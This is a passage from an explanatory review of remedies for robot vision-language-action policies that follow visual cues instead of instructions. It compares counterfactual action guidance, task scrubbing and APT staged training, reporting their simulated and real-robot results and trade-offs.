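Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, works when the robot is running. It applies the subtraction of a partial-input prediction to movements:

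guided movement = image-only movement + ω · (full movement − image-only movement)

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the image-only policy would move the gripper 10 cm to the left and the ordinary policy would move it 2 cm to the left. The instruction has shifted the movement 8 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 12 cm, so the gripper moves 2 cm to the right. If ω is too large, the movements become inaccurate.

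The image-only movement can come from the same policy without its instruction or from a separately trained image-only policy. The separate policy worked better overall. On LIBERO-CF, using it raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered its rate of doing the original task from 60.9% to 36.2%. For π0, guidance mostly just reduced the rate of doing the original task, from 45.0% to 25.8%. Success on new tasks rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

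The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real Franka arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one of each alternative. Guidance raised average success by 17.2 percentage points. In a further experiment, they varied the number of demonstrations for four of the alternative tasks and ran ten trials of each. The totals were:

| Demonstrations per alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
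|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations per task helped more than guidance alone, and using both helped most. The separate image-only policy roughly doubled memory use and increased the time to compute each series of movements from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

### Making a visual cue unreliable during training

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied irrelevant cues such as the camera angle. They trained policies on two tasks, each with its own angle, and then tested each task with the other's angle. Their method, task scrubbing, applies gradient reversal to the policy's visual representation, so that a small classifier trained alongside the policy fails to identify the task from it. The method does not change the images.

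The table shows results from LIBERO simulations with swapped angles, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Correct task: ordinary | Correct task: scrubbed | Followed the cue: ordinary | Followed the cue: scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 48 | 99 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 28 |

SmolVLA never followed the cue, so reliance on it depends on the model as well as the data. SmolVLA's improvement must therefore have another cause, perhaps better handling of unfamiliar combinations. One of the three π0.5 runs still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and π0.5's average success with the original angles fell from 66% to 45%.

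As with hypothesis-only classifiers, a newly trained classifier could still identify the task from the representation afterward. Gerigk and colleagues think the method works because the representation keeps changing during training, which makes the instruction the more stable guide to the task. A simpler method that penalized attention to images was less effective, leaving π0 still following the cue in 68% of trials.

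On a real two-armed robot, the cue was the color of a cup together with the background. Scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success rate on swapped combinations from 47.5% to 92.5%, and raised the rate for a variant with a different vision-language model from 0% to 100%. Each figure comes from one training run. The researchers chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by how well it worked on swapped combinations in simulation, and they never tested it with more than two tasks at a time.

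### Learning movements before language

Two other remedies deliberately train an image-only policy first. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, the first stage learns which movements are possible in a scene. The second keeps most of that model fixed and adds layers that use the instruction to choose among those movements. Replacing the image with the first stage's features can increase the information the instruction adds, although the paper's analysis claims it can't. If four scenes each have their own task, the image identifies the task and the instruction adds nothing. But if the features no longer distinguish the scenes, the instruction can add up to 2 bits. This increase may be one reason to train in two stages.

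Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea in *APT* to the action expert, the part of a policy that generates continuous movements. They argue that when the action expert starts from random weights, as it usually does, it learns visual shortcuts and its gradients damage the pretrained language model. APT first trains the action expert on images and movements with the vision-language model fixed. It then adds the instruction and trains the action expert further. The best version trains the vision-language model too.

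In simulation, the robot had to pick one of several objects and place it in a container. With the same architecture, adding the first stage raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers.

APT's paper also used LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test that either swaps the positions of objects or requests a different object in the same scene. These are averages over its four suites:

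| Policy | Objects moved | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT (best version) | 27 | 28 |

LangForce responded better than π0.5 to new requests but worse to moved objects. The APT researchers suggest that LangForce relies too heavily on language, which would fit an instruction shortcut. Even APT failed in more than 70% of trials with new requests and more than 70% with moved objects. On a real robot, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with unfamiliar objects, compared with 36 for π0.5, but the first stage may not account for the whole difference because the two policies also differ in other ways.

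Lin and colleagues do the reverse and pretrain without images. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short motions, each with a description, and train a policy to produce the motion from the description and the robot's joint and gripper state. Mixing this image-free training with ordinary pretraining raised success on real tasks by 45 points over no pretraining, to 83.3%. The gain includes the benefit of ordinary pretraining, so it overstates what the image-free data contributed.

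### Choosing a remedy

None of these remedies requires altered images, and only the first in the table requires new demonstrations.

| Remedy | What the team changes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Record other tasks in the same scenes | Data | An operator and the robot |
| Counterfactual labels | Data | A way to produce correct labels for existing recordings |
| LangForce | Training objective | A second pass through part of the model during training |
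| Task scrubbing | Training objective | Task labels, and a test with swapped cues to set its strength |
| APT | Order of training | A large, varied set of demonstrations for the best results |
| Language-only motions | Pretraining data | Descriptions of short motions |
| Action guidance | Movements at run time | More computation and, for the better version, an image-only policy |

*CAST* (2025) tested the second row by adding counterfactual labels to existing robot data. When extra objects made several actions plausible, the resulting policy succeeded about twice as often as an otherwise identical one trained on the original labels.

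New demonstrations are the most direct repair because they raise H(ℓ | v). Lian and colleagues also recommend collecting more scenes with several possible tasks. The real-robot trials with π0.5 suggest that a few demonstrations per task can make a large difference, although 40 trials per condition is a small sample. Changing the objective makes more sense when a team can't re-record a large dataset. But if every scene in that dataset has only one task, the policy has to learn from pretraining or other scenes what to do there under another instruction. Guidance has the same limit, since it can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

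The real-robot results in these studies come mostly from picking up and placing objects, often with 10 to 30 trials per condition. The larger comparisons, including LIBERO-CF and LIBERO-PRO, are all simulated. A team should therefore repeat the test on its own robot, first requesting each feasible task in the same scene and then moving the named objects. In each trial, it should record which task the robot attempts and whether it succeeds.
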